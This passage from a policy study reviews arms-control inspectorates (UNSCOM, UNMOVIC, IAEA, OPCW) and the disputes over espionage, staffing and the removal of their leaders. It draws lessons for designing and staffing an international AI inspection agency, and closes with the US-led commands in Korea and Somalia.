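Lippman and Goshko (1999) reported in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* that when the first reports appeared in January 1999, American officials admitted receiving intelligence from the inspectors but called it a by-product of their work. A day later, officials confirmed the scanner operation and admitted keeping some of the intelligence for American purposes, but said it had been of little value against Saddam. One senior official insisted that every American on UNSCOM's teams had worked for UNSCOM.

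Spokesmen for the White House, State Department, Pentagon and CIA would not repeat that denial to Gellman for his March article. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reported that a White House spokesman acknowledged intelligence gathering but would not discuss whether UNSCOM had been told. Ekéus doubted the story about the antennas because, he said, Iraqi technicians took the relay stations apart all the time and would have noticed anything that did not belong there. The scanner operation is therefore well established. The camera operation is likely, but the evidence for it comes mainly from one newspaper's anonymous sources.

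An adviser to the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, told Gellman that UNSCOM had violated its mandate by helping to create an American intelligence system. American officials replied that the same people hid the weapons and protected Saddam, so nobody could spy on one activity without spying on the other. This is a reasonable defence of the scanners, but it does not explain the interest in ordinary army communications. Annan's advisers also had a motive for talking, since some of them admitted that he wanted to pressure Butler to resign.

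The most serious charge was that the intercepts helped the United States choose targets for the US and British air strikes of December 1998. The Arms Control Association attributes this charge to press reports based on sources in Annan's office.

### The end of UNSCOM

The newspaper reports came too late to have ended the inspections. Iraq had made American inspectors leave in November 1997 and had stopped cooperating altogether on 31 October 1998. Butler withdrew the remaining staff on 16 December, just before the air strikes. Iraq had also been hiding weapons and documents since 1991, long before anyone carried a scanner, so it would probably have obstructed even a fully independent commission.

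The reports made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and now American officials had confirmed part of the accusation. When Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador, briefed the Security Council in April 1999 on a panel's proposals for future inspections, Butler was absent. UN officials said he was "not invited", the Inter Press Service reported. His term ended in June, and the UN appointed no successor. Duelfer ran what remained of UNSCOM until December, according to the United Nations, even though he was the official the CIA had reportedly told about the antennas.

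Iraq then had no UNSCOM or UNMOVIC inspectors for almost four years, during which it resumed work on prohibited missiles. The spying contributed to this gap, but so did the air strikes, the Security Council's quarrel over sanctions, and Iraq's own reasons for keeping inspectors out.

### The new rules under Resolution 1284

Amorim's panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The Security Council followed this advice in Resolution 1284, which created UNMOVIC on 17 December 1999. Eleven members voted in favour, while China, France, Russia and Malaysia abstained, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *A Year After US-UK Bombing of Iraq, Security Council Adopts New Resolution* (1999). UNMOVIC therefore began without the full support of the great powers.

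UNMOVIC's executive chairman, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, wrote the organisational plan, which the United Nations (2000) published the following April. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* later compared the two systems in detail.

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters staff | Mostly lent and paid by governments | UN employees on fixed-term contracts |
| Visiting inspectors | Lent for one mission at a time | Trained specialists on a list, with short-term UN contracts when needed |
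| Training | A few days at most, then learning on the job | Several weeks before deployment |
| Equipment | Mostly lent by governments | Mostly bought by UNMOVIC |
| Satellite images | Almost entirely from governments | Largely commercial |
| Intelligence from governments | Selected senior staff dealt with national agencies | Only the chairman and one small office received it, and UNMOVIC gave none back |

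Article 100 barred UNMOVIC's staff from taking instructions from governments. The chairman could accept government-paid experts only in special circumstances. Governments no longer had a right to know whom UNMOVIC hired. In October 2002 a British minister told Parliament that, as far as he knew, seven British nationals worked there full-time, but that UNMOVIC had no duty to inform his government (Hansard 2002). By the end UNMOVIC had trained 350 specialists from more than 50 countries, according to UN News' *Iraq*.

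The intelligence rule had one exception, which let UNMOVIC ask a government to clarify its information and tell it what information would be useful. This was sensible because a tip about an underground factory is of little use if inspectors can't ask where the entrance is. But asking also gave the government an idea of what the inspectors suspected.

The inspectors still depended on the United States for U-2 flights. It owned and flew the planes, although they operated at the inspectors' direction, according to UN News' *UN inspectors carry out first U-2 surveillance flights in Iraq* (2003). When Iraq complained in March 2003 that two U-2s were in the air at once, the inspectors had to ask Washington to suspend the flights, according to a US official cited in Dawn's *U-2 flights suspended* (2003). Employing inspectors under UN contracts also didn't prevent outsiders from eavesdropping on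 them. Blix later said he suspected that the United States had bugged his home and office.

### 731 inspections and the search after the war

Because Iraq rejected Resolution 1284, UNMOVIC had more than two years to recruit and train. Inspectors returned on 27 November 2002, while American forces were gathering in the Gulf. By 18 March 2003, when UNMOVIC withdrew them just before the American-led invasion, they had carried out 731 inspections, more than six a day, at 411 sites, including 88 that no UN inspector had visited before.

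The inspectors found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons and no evidence that Iraq was making more. They found a small number of empty chemical warheads. They also established that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missiles could fly further than 150 km, and supervised the destruction of about 70 of them. Blix said afterwards that the inspectors had gone to many sites on the advice of intelligence agencies but had found something at only three, and that none of it was a weapon of mass destruction.

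After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than 1,000 people, searched for well over a year with no government to obstruct it. Duelfer, the former deputy head of UNSCOM, led the group in its later stages. The group concluded in its 2004 report that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had probably destroyed its biological weapons soon afterwards. It found some old chemical shells but no sign of new production, and agreed that Iraq had broken the limit on missile range.

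UNMOVIC's findings therefore hold up well, much better than the American and British claims that Iraq had active stockpiles. But UNMOVIC had not declared Iraq free of weapons. Blix told the Security Council in early 2003 that Iraq had not accounted for much of its old arsenal and that the inspectors needed months more. He later admitted he had privately suspected that Iraq was still hiding weapons. His staff shared much of the general suspicion but reported only what they could support with evidence.

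### Independence and expertise

UNMOVIC concluded that an inspectorate should hire its own staff, because people on loan will always seem to owe their first loyalty to their governments. It was judging its own rules, but it also acknowledged their drawbacks. People with the rarest skills were still hard to recruit, and experienced staff were so scarce that the inspection and report-writing sections competed for them.

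The two bodies' results do not show which staffing system finds more weapons. UNSCOM found large stocks because Iraq still had them in 1991, and UNMOVIC found little because Iraq and UNSCOM had destroyed nearly everything by then. UNMOVIC also had time to train, a steady income and better commercial satellite images, and the threat of an invasion backed its inspections. It used UNSCOM's archives and kept perhaps a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff, so its success depended partly on knowledge collected by experts on loan to UNSCOM.

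It is equally uncertain whether UN employment prevented espionage. UNMOVIC inspected Iraq for less than four months, whereas the known eavesdropping through UNSCOM began in UNSCOM's fifth year. According to the Arms Control Association, the new contracts were partly meant to keep intelligence agents off the teams, but the UN could still hire an agent without knowing it. Direct recruitment does make it harder for a government to choose which of its people gets a particular job.

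The camera operation suggests that who controls the equipment can matter as much as who employs the inspectors. The hidden antennas would have worked even if every inspector had been a UN employee, as long as American technicians built and serviced the relay stations. But New Zealand lent the specialists who ran UNSCOM's communications centre in Baghdad, and they caused no known scandal. An inspectorate might therefore accept lent staff for many jobs, provided that no single interested state supplies the people who install the monitoring equipment, check it and handle what it collects.

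### Recruiting inspectors for AI

The Iraq inspections are a poor model for the powers of an AI inspectorate. Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions, and the Security Council imposed the inspections on it. UNMOVIC thought the inspectors' sweeping access was unlikely to be a model for other cases, and the United States and China could not be forced to grant it. The staffing problems are more similar, because weapons inspection and AI inspection both require knowledge that is concentrated in a few places.

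An AI agency could start quickly, as UNSCOM did, by borrowing engineers from the few American and Chinese companies that employ most of them. Some of those engineers would later return to competitors of the laboratories they had inspected. A rule like Article 100 would not stop them from using what they had learned, though it would forbid them to take orders from their companies while they worked for the agency, because it covers instructions from "any other authority external to the Organization" as well as from governments.

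Hiring the engineers outright would weaken their ties to employers and governments, but their skills may be out of date within a year or two of their leaving an AI company. A permanent inspectorate could therefore become more independent but less competent. UNMOVIC hardly faced this problem, because a chemist who made nerve agents in the 1980s could still recognise a nerve agent plant in 2002. A list of part-time specialists like UNMOVIC's would keep inspectors' skills current, but only because they would still work for the companies that the agency inspects.

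Dividing the work by the expertise it requires would help. Inspectors from many countries could learn to count chips, check seals and read power meters in a few weeks. Far fewer people could judge whether a new training method breaks a rule, so the agency might borrow specialists for this and put permanent staff in charge of them. UNMOVIC found that inspectors from countries without weapons programmes brought other skills and viewpoints that sometimes changed a team's judgement. Recruiting from many countries would also make it harder for Beijing to describe the agency as American, or for Washington to describe it as Chinese. MIRI's paired inspectors, by contrast, openly serve their two governments.

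The monitoring equipment may be a greater risk than the inspectors. If technicians did in a data centre what the Americans reportedly did in Iraq, they would be much closer to valuable secrets. Engineers from several states would need to open some of the devices after repairs, because checking them before installation would not be enough.

A one-way intelligence rule would also be hard to maintain. An agency looking for secret data centres would probably depend on American satellites and intercepts for many of its leads. Even if it told the Americans nothing in return, they could watch by satellite where its inspectors went next. Commercial satellite images would give the agency some leads of its own, but they show buildings rather than what the chips inside are doing.

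The Security Council dissolved UNMOVIC on 29 June 2007, and its staff's contracts expired on 10 July. World Politics Review's *U.N.'s Decision to Dissolve UNMOVIC is a Mistake* argued for keeping a small force of inspectors that could expand quickly. The argument is stronger for AI, because a list of trained specialists would go out of date faster. An agency founded during a crisis could not spend two years training inspectors, and would probably have to borrow staff from the governments and companies it was supposed to inspect.

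## The nuclear and chemical weapons agencies, and AI agencies modelled on them

Two permanent inspectorates have lasted much longer than UNMOVIC, which closed after seven years. The IAEA, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which opened in The Hague in 1997, verifies the destruction of chemical weapons and inspects chemical factories. Both agencies employ their own inspectors and forbid them to take instructions from governments. Most plans for an AI inspectorate borrow from one of these agencies.

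### Hiring and rotating inspectors

Under the IAEA's statute, the Director General must hire staff mainly for competence and integrity, but must also consider wide geographical recruitment and each member's contributions to the agency. States that pay more can therefore openly expect more of the jobs. The statute also calls for as few permanent staff as possible. Most professional staff start on a three-year contract and leave after about seven years, although the agency can keep inspectors for longer.

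The OPCW is stricter and limits nearly all its staff to seven years. This spreads the posts among more countries and brings in people with recent experience, but it also makes inspectors leave just as they have become good at the job. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) blames the limit for a brain drain. The limit may also weaken independence, because an inspector who expects to need a job at home in two years has a reason not to annoy the government there.

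Pay would be a bigger problem for an AI agency. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' salaries at the two agencies at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and those of senior engineers at the leading AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors and an entire budget of less than €100 million. Hiring 100 AI engineers at industry salaries would cost $50 million to $300 million a year.

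### How a state can refuse an inspector

A state can reject individual inspectors from either agency, but the rules differ. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, the Director General proposes a named inspector and needs the state's consent, which the state can withdraw at any time. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the agency's 35-state Board of Governors. Under an additional protocol that many states have accepted, an inspector counts as approved unless the state objects within three months.

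The Chemical Weapons Convention makes it harder for states to refuse inspectors. The OPCW sends each state a list of inspectors, and anyone the state does not reject within 30 days is approved. A state can object later, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the OPCW has announced an inspection, the state cannot remove anyone from the team. In a challenge inspection, the team may not include nationals of the requesting state or the inspected state.

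States can get round these rules by refusing visas. In 2021 Syria refused one to the leading technical expert on the OPCW team checking its declaration of chemical weapons. The team held no full round of consultations in Syria for the next two years.

### Iran's removal of experienced inspectors

Iran has repeatedly used its right to refuse inspectors. In January 2007, a month after the UN Security Council imposed sanctions, it barred 38 IAEA inspectors. In 2010 it barred two more, accusing them of a false report. On 16 September 2023, soon after the United States, Britain, France and Germany had criticised it at a board meeting, Iran withdrew its approval of several others. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said that Iran had now removed about a third of the agency's core group of most experienced inspectors for the country, including people with unique knowledge of enrichment.

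Iran replied that more than 100 approved inspectors remained, which was true but did not address the loss of experience. In January 2023 an inspector at the underground Fordow plant noticed that Iran had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges without telling the agency. A new inspector could easily have missed the change. Iran reportedly withdrew its approval of the inspector who noticed it before it removed the larger group.

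Grossi condemned the decision but conceded that the safeguards agreement formally allowed it. In June 2024 the board called on Iran to reverse the decision. That November Iran offered to consider four experienced replacements. But the board censured Iran again the same month, and Iran did not accept the replacements.

After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the agency's inspectors left the country. They returned to some undamaged sites later that year, but by November they had not visited the bombed enrichment plants. By then the agency could no longer confirm the location of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Iran also ended an agreement to restore inspections that it had reached in September with Rafael Grossi, the agency's director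 general.

States have a reasonable motive for wanting the right to refuse inspectors, since some inspectors in Iraq worked with national intelligence services. But the right is more dangerous for AI, because a state could reject the few specialists able to judge a new training method and still leave the agency with plenty of inspectors to count chips. A treaty could reduce the damage by keeping a rejected inspector in place until the state accepts a replacement with the same speciality.

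### Dues, senior posts, experts and intelligence

The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget. At the OPCW, which follows the UN's scale of assessments, it pays about 22% and China about 20%. Larger contributors get no extra votes, but they gain some power from when they pay. Since the 1980s, the United States has paid many international bodies late in the year because of how Congress budgets.

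Member governments can stop an agency's inspections without voting against them, by withholding their dues. Suppose an agency has no reserves, spends evenly through the year and receives all its other dues on 1 January. If a member that owes 22% of the dues pays nothing, the money runs out around 12 October. If a second member that owes 20% also pays nothing, it runs out around 31 July.

Senior posts also tend to go to nationals of powerful states. At the IAEA, an American has usually run the management department and a Russian the nuclear energy department, while Chinese officials have run technical cooperation since 2015. In a leaked cable from October 2009, an American diplomat wrote that Yukiya Amano, the incoming Director General, had said he was "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", including senior appointments. This is an American account of a private conversation,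 and Amano may have been flattering his hosts.

Governments also donate staff, whom the IAEA calls "cost-free experts". They work under the agency's rules, but a government pays for them. The United States has been the largest supplier since the 1970s. Most do technical jobs such as developing instruments or analysing data. This arrangement gives the agency skills it could not otherwise afford, but it also gives donors some influence over which problems the agency works on.

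Intelligence gives a few states a different kind of influence, because they can choose what to pass on and when. Israel destroyed a suspected Syrian reactor in September 2007, but the United States gave the IAEA its information about the building only in April 2008, when inspectors could no longer see it intact. The agency can test only the evidence it receives. In 2003 it quickly showed that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries.

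A powerful state can also limit inspections at home. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse an OPCW inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples out of the country for analysis. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows neither exception, but no other state has made the United States drop them.

### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first Director-General in 1997. In 2000 the member states unanimously gave him a second term, to run until May 2005. By early 2002 the United States wanted him removed. American officials accused him of mismanaging the organisation's finances, confronting member states and seeking roles that were not his.

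Bustani thought the real reason was his effort to persuade Iraq to join the convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there while the United States was preparing its case for war. He later said that John Bolton, the American under secretary of state for arms control, came to The Hague, told him to leave within 24 hours and remarked that he knew where Bustani's children lived. Bolton, by contrast, has said he offered Bustani a dignified exit.

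The American complaints had some basis. The OPCW was short of money and had cut back its inspections in 2001, and other Western governments were also unhappy with how Bustani ran it. But late payments by members, including the United States, had caused part of the shortage. It is plausible that the United States wanted him removed because of Iraq, but this is hard to prove because governments usually give the most respectable of their reasons for dismissing someone.

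The removal took about a month.

1. Washington asked Brazil to recall Bustani. Brazil refused, and since he was an international civil servant it had no formal power to order him home.
2. In March 2002 the United States proposed a vote of no confidence in the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council. It won 17 votes, with 5 against and 18 abstentions, well short of the required two-thirds of the whole council.
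3. The United States then called a special session of all the member states and let it be known that its contributions were at risk if Bustani stayed.
4. On 22 April the session dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Russia, China and Brazil voted against.

The motion to remove the head of the OPCW needed a two-thirds majority, not counting abstentions. It passed easily, with 48 votes out of 55, although fewer than half of the 98 states taking part supported it. Those 48 states were about a third of the OPCW's 145 members at the time. The organisation's convention contained no procedure for removing its head.

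Bustani complained to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment cases for many international bodies. In July 2003 it ruled in his favour. The judges rejected the OPCW's argument that the tribunal had no jurisdiction over a political decision by member states. They held that a fixed term protects the independence of an organisation's head, and that member states could not end it at will. They also found that the reasons given for his dismissal were too vague and that he had not had a proper chance to answer them. The tribunal set the dismissal aside and awarded him his salary for the rest of the term and €50,000 in moral damages.

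Bustani did not get his job back. By the time of the ruling, Rogelio Pfirter, an Argentine diplomat, had been running the OPCW for a year, and the United States had invaded Iraq four months earlier. The OPCW, rather than the United States, paid the damages, so all its members shared the cost.

The United States does not always win such contests. It opposed a third term for the IAEA's Mohamed ElBaradei, and the Washington Post reported in December 2004 that American officials had searched intercepts of his phone calls for evidence against him. Few other states backed the campaign, and he was reappointed in 2005. An AI agency could protect its head by listing the grounds for dismissal and letting a tribunal rule before a dismissal took effect. MIRI's draft treaty instead appears to prevent either the United States or China from recalling the Director-General on its own.

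### What 33 treaties show about inspectors

Andersson Sundén and colleagues wrote their comparison of inspection systems after a two-day research event in April 2026. They used a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre that covers 99 mechanisms for checking compliance, in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They call inspection "party-on-party" when states inspect each other, and "institutional" when a treaty sets up a new organisation or borrows the inspectors of an existing one.

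The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a clear example of party-on-party inspection. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked what left it, while their Soviet counterparts did the same at a plant in Utah.

Institutional inspectors appear in 47.4% of cases under multilateral treaties but only 4.9% under bilateral ones. These percentages are consistent with 18 of 38 multilateral mechanisms and 3 of 61 bilateral ones, for a total of 99. Andersson Sundén and colleagues see a strong precedent for a neutral agency in any multilateral AI treaty, because many states cannot easily organise hundreds of mutual inspections and a neutral finding is harder to dismiss as political. But more than half of the multilateral mechanisms used no agency. The precedent is much clearer for a treaty between the United States and China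 alone, which would almost certainly use national inspectors.

The most useful finding for AI is that inspectors who work for an institution use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom treaty parties send to check each other. A permanent agency can install cameras and seals, maintain them for decades and employ people to read the data. For example, the organisation that monitors nuclear testing has a network of 337 facilities. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore want to monitor computing power continuously and visit sites when something looks wrong.

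Part of the gap may come from how the database classifies monitoring. Rival states also watch each other from a distance, but with their own satellites and listening stations. All ten clauses in the database that protect these systems from interference are in bilateral treaties, as are all seven that prohibit concealment. The two kinds of inspector may therefore differ more in who owns the equipment than in how much they watch. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would like a multilateral AI treaty to protect national monitoring as well, which would be new.

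Remote monitoring also depends on the host's cooperation. Iran stopped giving the IAEA surveillance recordings in February 2021 and removed 27 of the agency's cameras in June 2022. A data centre's operator could unplug a power meter just as easily. The loss of signal would at least alert inspectors, but this would help only if the treaty specified a response.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that certain anomalies in computing data should trigger an inspection automatically, without any state having to accuse another. No state requested a challenge inspection in the first 28 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, even after chemical attacks in Syria, which supports their proposal. But somebody has to set the trigger. If it were too sensitive, ordinary changes in a company's workload would set it off, and if governments could adjust it, they would argue over the threshold instead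 of the accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave both the triggers and the staffing of their proposed agency to later work.

### Belfield's International AI Agency

Besides the allied partnership, Belfield proposed an International AI Agency in 2024. Like the IAEA, it would spread the benefits of a technology and check that nobody misused it. It would grow in five steps: national AI safety institutes test the most capable models, the institutes form a closer network, international summits agree on safeguards, the agency starts monitoring compliance, and it tries out audits and inspections of data centres.

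The agency would monitor and harmonise national rules rather than replace them. National regulators would require companies to report large training runs and, later, how they used their data centres. Belfield describes one method in which an auditor sends mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not return a solution in time, it may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

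States would cooperate to get the most advanced chips, because under a companion treaty only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import them. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the sensitive nuclear goods that exporters control. That makes the threat of cutting off chips credible against a country like Brazil, but much less so against the United States, whose own companies design them.

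The gradual approach is politically sensible, but an agency that grows out of national institutes would start with staff on national payrolls, as UNSCOM did. It would become independent only if governments later let it hire its own inspectors. The governments with the best institutes would have the least reason to want that.

### The 2023 plan to certify countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system that would need far fewer international inspectors. An International AI Organization would certify countries, rather than companies or projects, for meeting minimum safety standards. National regulators would continue to deal with the companies, keeping company secrets away from foreign officials. A country without a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

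Enforcement would come through trade. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting chips to those countries. A country that did not impose the ban might lose its own certificate, so states would have to act together to avoid punishing a violator. This reverses the usual problem, in which punishment requires joint action and each state hopes that the others will bear the cost.

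The rule would work well against a small country, but enforcing it against the United States would require every other member to give up American AI products or lose its own certificate, and most members would probably change the rule first. The plan also covers only civilian AI, so it would exclude a military data centre even if that centre trained a similar model on the same chips.

The plan was modelled on the international aviation and shipping organisations and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. The Task Force relies largely on officials lent by other member governments for its inspections, while the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) runs its own audit programme. Aviation also has a lead state, the United States, whose Federal Aviation Administration assesses foreign regulators itself. After it downgraded Mexico in 2021, Mexican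 airlines could not add new routes to the United States for more than two years.

Trager and colleagues wanted the organisation's board to include AI experts, civil society, states with leading AI companies and states without them. Their executive summary does not divide the seats among these groups. They hoped for a global summit and then agreement on the structure within six months. Summits followed in Britain, South Korea, France and India, but none produced a certifying organisation.

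At the UN in September 2026, governments were still suggesting different starting points. Türkiye wanted a UN convention, Singapore a framework convention and Britain a set of global principles, according to *Look to the Skies*, a November 2026 essay. The essay also recommends ICAO as a model, arguing that aviation is a better precedent than nuclear weapons because AI, like flying, is already part of daily life.

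The Economist's *Demis Hassabis has a plan to harness AI safely* reports that in July 2026 Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American testing body, funded by the industry and modelled on the private agency that regulates American stockbrokers. His plan also relies on market access, as he expects other countries to comply to keep their access to American technology and customers. Sam Altman of OpenAI prefers an international effort coordinated by America. Both plans would be quicker to set up than a treaty organisation, but they would give foreign governments little say over who tested the models. In Hassabis's plan, the companies under test would also pay the testers.

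### The November 2026 model and smaller designs

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint in developing frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. A day later, in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they added that limits on developing and releasing frontier models could be verified, reported and "independently audited".

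How convincing independent auditors would be depends on whom they are independent of. A private American firm could be independent of an American AI company but not of the US government, which can license it, fund it or withhold clearances from its staff, so Beijing would have little reason to trust its findings. Auditors from a neutral agency would be more convincing, but only about 3 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms in the Uppsala database used a neutral inspectorate. If the auditors were American and Chinese officials instead, the arrangement would closely resemble MIRI's paired inspectors.

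An analysis in War on the Rocks describes a middle course in which national laws would require AI companies and data centres to keep tamper-evident records. A secretariat governed jointly by the parties would receive a narrow selection of these records, compare them with lists of chips and ask for access if the two did not match. Most of its staff could then work at desks, with little exposure to companies' secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* gives some support to such designs. It finds that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, although some would need large investments in equipment.

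Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, would start even smaller. In July 2026 he pointed out that no multilateral body had technical staff who could examine an AI laboratory's work. He proposed a small UN evaluation unit, built partly from the UN's computing centre. AI companies would give it the same voluntary access they already give British and American government testers. He does not say who would direct the unit, how it would recruit or what it could do if a company refused.

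| Design | Who examines the companies | Why states or companies would cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Belfield's agency | National regulators at first, perhaps international inspectors later | Access to advanced chips |
| Trager and colleagues' organisation | National regulators, or the organisation where a state asks for it | Access to markets and perhaps chips |
| Hassabis's testing body | An American agency funded by the industry | Access to American technology and customers |
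| The War on the Rocks secretariat | A jointly governed staff that checks records and requests visits | Consequences agreed in advance |
| Accascina's UN unit | UN evaluators | A credential that other countries would trust |

The number of inspectors an agency needed would depend partly on what it monitored. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found 101 public cloud regions with AI chips in only 30 countries. The United States and China had 49 of these regions. A body the size of the OPCW could visit each region several times a year, though the count excludes many private data centres. But Gomes's main concern is models whose weights anyone can download. People can run the smaller ones on ordinary computers, which no inspectorate could visit. Gomes therefore wants safeguards in the chips as well as an institution similar to the IAEA.

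Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, doubts that a single institution is the right goal. He would build expertise in many countries and connect it through common standards, much as separate organisations manage the internet's technical rules and addresses. This would ease the shortage of qualified people that every design in the table faces, and make it harder for one government to capture the whole system by removing its head or withholding its dues. But a network of experts has no right to enter a data centre in a country that objects, so governments would still have to give that right to somebody.

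## Military forces led by one state: Korea, Somalia and NATO's radar aircraft

Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW has armed forces. If a state defies their inspectors, the agencies can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. The UN's founders expected the council to have troops on call, but it never got them. It has had to rely on willing states to fight its wars, often with the United States in the lead.

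### The forces the Charter promised

Under the original plan, set out in Articles 43 to 47 of the United Nations' *Chapter VII*, each member state would sign an agreement with the Security Council to supply troops, bases and rights of passage when the council called for them. The agreement would set the number and type of its forces, their readiness and their general location. Members would also keep air force units immediately available for urgent action. A Military Staff Committee, made up of the chiefs of staff of the five permanent members, would help the council plan operations and give the forces strategic direction. A state without a seat on the council could take part in decisions about its own contingent.

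The drafters postponed the hardest question. Under Article 47, states would work out who commanded these forces "subsequently".

The committee reported in April 1947. According to doc.surf's *Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter*, the five powers could agree on only 25 of the report's 41 articles. The Soviet Union wanted every permanent member to contribute forces of the same size and kind. The others wanted each member to contribute the kinds of forces it had most of, which would have let the United States supply much of the air and sea power. The Soviet Union also wanted the forces to stay in their own countries until the council called them and to withdraw soon after an operation ended, so that the deployments could not become a network of American bases.

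The five powers came closer to agreement on command. The council could appoint an overall commander for an operation, but each contingent would serve under an officer from its own country, who could contact his government directly about anything. Even in the force the founders imagined, contingents would therefore have answered to both the overall commander and their own governments.

No state has ever signed an Article 43 agreement, and the Military Staff Committee still meets with very little to do. The Soviet Union had reasonable grounds for wanting equal contributions, since they would have prevented any one state from dominating the force. But they would also have limited the force to what the weakest of the five permanent members could match. An AI enforcement force would face the same choice, because it would be fairer but much weaker if the United States could send no more cyber specialists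 than France.

### Korea in 1950

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950. The Soviet Union could not veto a response because it was boycotting the Security Council over who should hold China's seat. On 27 June President Truman announced that American air and naval forces were already helping South Korea, and a few hours later the council recommended that UN members help it.

On 7 July, in Resolution 84, the UN Security Council (1950) recommended that other members put their troops under a "unified command" led by the United States. It asked the United States to name the commander and to send the Council reports "as appropriate", and it let the command fly the UN flag at its own discretion. Seven states voted in favour, Egypt, India and Yugoslavia abstained, and the Soviet Union did not vote.

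The council kept very little control over the command. It had no right to approve the commander or his plans, and it set no geographical limit on the fighting and no end date for the command.

Truman appointed General Douglas MacArthur the next day in a statement (Truman Library, 1950). Truman also dismissed him, on 11 April 1951, after MacArthur had publicly challenged the policy of keeping the war out of China. The UN had no part in either decision. Many allied governments were relieved to see MacArthur go, but they could not have removed him themselves. MacArthur told a Senate hearing the following month that he had "no direct connection with the United Nations whatsoever", and that officials in Washington censored his reports to it.

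The UN could influence the war's aims only in general terms. In October 1950 the General Assembly recommended steps to ensure stable conditions throughout Korea, which Washington treated as permission to advance into the North. China then entered the war, which lasted until July 1953. The Soviet delegate had returned to the Security Council in August 1950 and could veto any change to the command's instructions, even if most members supported it.

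Allies relied on persuasion to influence American decisions. In late 1950 Truman told reporters that the use of the atomic bomb was under active consideration, and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington. Attlee obtained a statement that Truman hoped never to use the bomb and wished to keep him informed, but he did not get a veto. This is unsurprising, given that Americans made up nearly 90% of the foreign troops in Korea at the armistice. The United States had about 300,000 troops there, and the other contributing UN members had about 40,000 between them.

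### The Korean command today

The United Nations Command still helps to maintain the armistice, 73 years after it was signed, and controls access to the southern half of the demilitarised zone. The American general who leads it also commands US forces in South Korea and the joint American and South Korean command.

Despite its name, the United Nations Command in Korea is not a UN body. The UN does not fund it, appoint its commander or give it orders. In 1975 the General Assembly passed two rival resolutions on dissolving the command, one of which made dissolution depend on new arrangements for the armistice. Neither led to its dissolution. In 1994 Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali told North Korea's foreign minister that the Security Council had only recommended creating the command, and that dissolving it was a matter for the United States.

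The missing end date explains much of this. Once the council has approved an open-ended mission, any permanent member that likes the arrangement can veto a resolution to end it. A council that authorised one state to enforce an AI treaty could avoid this problem by making the authority expire unless renewed. The lead state would then have to persuade the others to continue, although a rival could end a justified operation early by refusing to renew it.

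### Several chains of command in Somalia

In Korea the chain of command was at least clear. In Somalia in 1993 there were several, and they ran through the same city.

The United States led the intervention in Somalia at first. In late 1992 it offered to organise a force to protect food deliveries during a famine, and the UN Security Council accepted. According to UN Peacekeeping, the force had contingents from 24 countries and quickly secured its objectives under American leadership. Dixon's *United Nations Operation in Somalia II* recounts that the United States handed command to the UN in May 1993 and took a supporting role. The new operation, UNOSOM II, also had a much harder task, which included disarming the militias.

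On paper UNOSOM II had one military commander, the Turkish general Çevik Bir. In practice, the orders came from several places.

- Bir's American deputy, Thomas Montgomery, also commanded the US forces in Somalia, and in that role he answered to US Central Command in Florida.
- A Quick Reaction Force of 1,167 Americans stood ready to rescue UN troops. It remained under American operational control and could respond only if Central Command approved, according to Wikipedia's *United Nations Operation in Somalia II*.
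- Task Force Ranger, which arrived in August to capture the militia leader Mohamed Farah Aidid, reported straight to Central Command, outside both Bir's authority and Montgomery's.
- Italy disagreed with the hunt for Aidid. When the UN asked it to recall its general, who preferred to negotiate, Rome refused.

On 3 October 1993 Task Force Ranger raided a building in Mogadishu to seize two of Aidid's aides. Militiamen shot down two helicopters, and 18 American soldiers died in the fighting, along with hundreds of Somalis. The UN's commander had no part in planning the raid, but the rescue depended on Malaysian armoured vehicles and Pakistani tanks from his force. These took hours to assemble because nobody had arranged for them to take part.

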